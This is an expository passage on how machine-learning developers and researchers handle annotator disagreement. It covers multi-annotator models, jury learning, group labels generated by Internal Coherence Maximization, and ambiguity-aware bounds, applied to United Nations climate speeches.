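If disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, a developer can choose whose answer a model should give. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models with a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share most of the model, so what it learns from one person's labels can help it predict another's. A developer can use the majority answer across the outputs, or use their spread to see where people are likely to disagree. But an output trained to predict one annotator's labels can't show how people who never labelled anything would answer.

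In 2022, Gordon and colleagues introduced *jury learning*, in which a model predicts how individual annotators would judge an item. The developer decides who should be represented by specifying the make-up of a jury, whose predicted votes determine the answer.

Who annotates a post can change its majority label. Suppose 80% of the people a post targets find it hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. If targeted people are 10% of the annotators, 35% of the votes will be for "hateful" ($0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3$). If they are half of the annotators, the share rises to 55%, and the majority label becomes "hateful".

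Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that content moderators using jury learning chose more diverse juries than the full set of annotators, which acts as an implicit jury in ordinary training. The chosen juries changed 14% of toxicity decisions. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but whether the new decisions were better depends on whose views ought to count.

Dividing votes by group makes the shortage of votes worse. Ten votes on an item may give a rough overall picture but could include only one from the group a developer cares about. This is a reason to try ICM, which can label examples for a group without asking its members. Pei (2026) took this approach in a thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*. On OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions, ICM's examples worked about as well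 as gold ones. The scores match those that Mahbub, Pei and Feng reported for political groups, so they probably come from the same experiment and aren't independent confirmation. On a dataset of personal preferences over replies, the model scored 77.37% with ICM's examples and 77.97% with gold ones.

Pei also tested whether people could correct the generated examples. The results suggest that limited corrections can work, but can't be compared with the main scores because Pei ran this test on a different part of the data.

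These results are compatible with those of the competition, where demographic facts hardly helped language models, because predicting a group's majority answer is different from predicting one member's answer. If a group splits 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer is right about the group but wrong about 40% of its members. Group labels are therefore better for summarising what a population thinks than for personalising a chatbot.

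What a model has learned about a group may also be outdated or stereotyped, so a developer still needs some real answers from the group to check ICM's labels.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Researchers often want a total rather than a label for each item, such as the share of speeches that express a certain idea. They can calculate a range for that total without deciding the ambiguous cases. Nakamura and colleagues call the ends of this range *ambiguity-aware bounds*. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive:

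$$\frac{\text{clear positives}}{\text{all texts}} \;\le\; \text{share of positives} \;\le\; \frac{\text{clear positives} + \text{ambiguous texts}}{\text{all texts}}$$

With 50 clear positives, 30 clear negatives and 20 ambiguous texts, the share of positives lies between 0.5 and 0.7. A researcher would get 0.5 by consistently applying the narrower reading and 0.7 by consistently applying the broader one. If annotators split evenly on the ambiguous texts, averaging their votes would give 0.6. Nakamura and colleagues object that such an average depends on how much weight each reading gets, and that nobody has justified those weights.

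The same arithmetic works for a model's accuracy. If a model is right on 70 of the 80 clear texts, its accuracy on those is 87.5%. Its accuracy on all 100 texts is between 70% and 90%, depending on which answers count as correct for the 20 ambiguous ones.

Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, because wrongly including a clear text only widens the bounds, while missing an ambiguous one can make them too narrow. To avoid reading every text, researchers can use disagreement among language models to estimate the share of ambiguous texts, then correct the estimate with a random sample that people have read. Suppose the models' disagreement flags 15% of a large collection. In the random sample, it flags 14% of the texts, but readers consider 20% ambiguous. The corrected estimate is $15 + (20 - 14) = 21\%$, so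 the bounds are 21 points apart.

Nakamura and colleagues tried this on the study of United Nations speeches about climate change, which has 4,525 speech segments. They read a random 200 with an improved codebook and judged 24 of them (12%) ambiguous, so a range for the share of speeches that present climate change as a security threat would be about 12 points wide. That is wide for a rare category, since fewer than 14% of the labels in the earlier sample of 100 were "yes".

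Nakamura and colleagues used a regression to test whether the permanent members of the Security Council and small island states use such language more or less than other countries. They labelled the ambiguous segments to make each estimated effect as small as possible, then as large as possible. The range was wide enough for defensible labels to reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Methods that assumed one correct label for every segment gave much more precise estimates, but the researchers consider that precision potentially misleading. They recommend improving the codebook before using the bounds, because the range may be too wide to be informative if many texts are still ambiguous.
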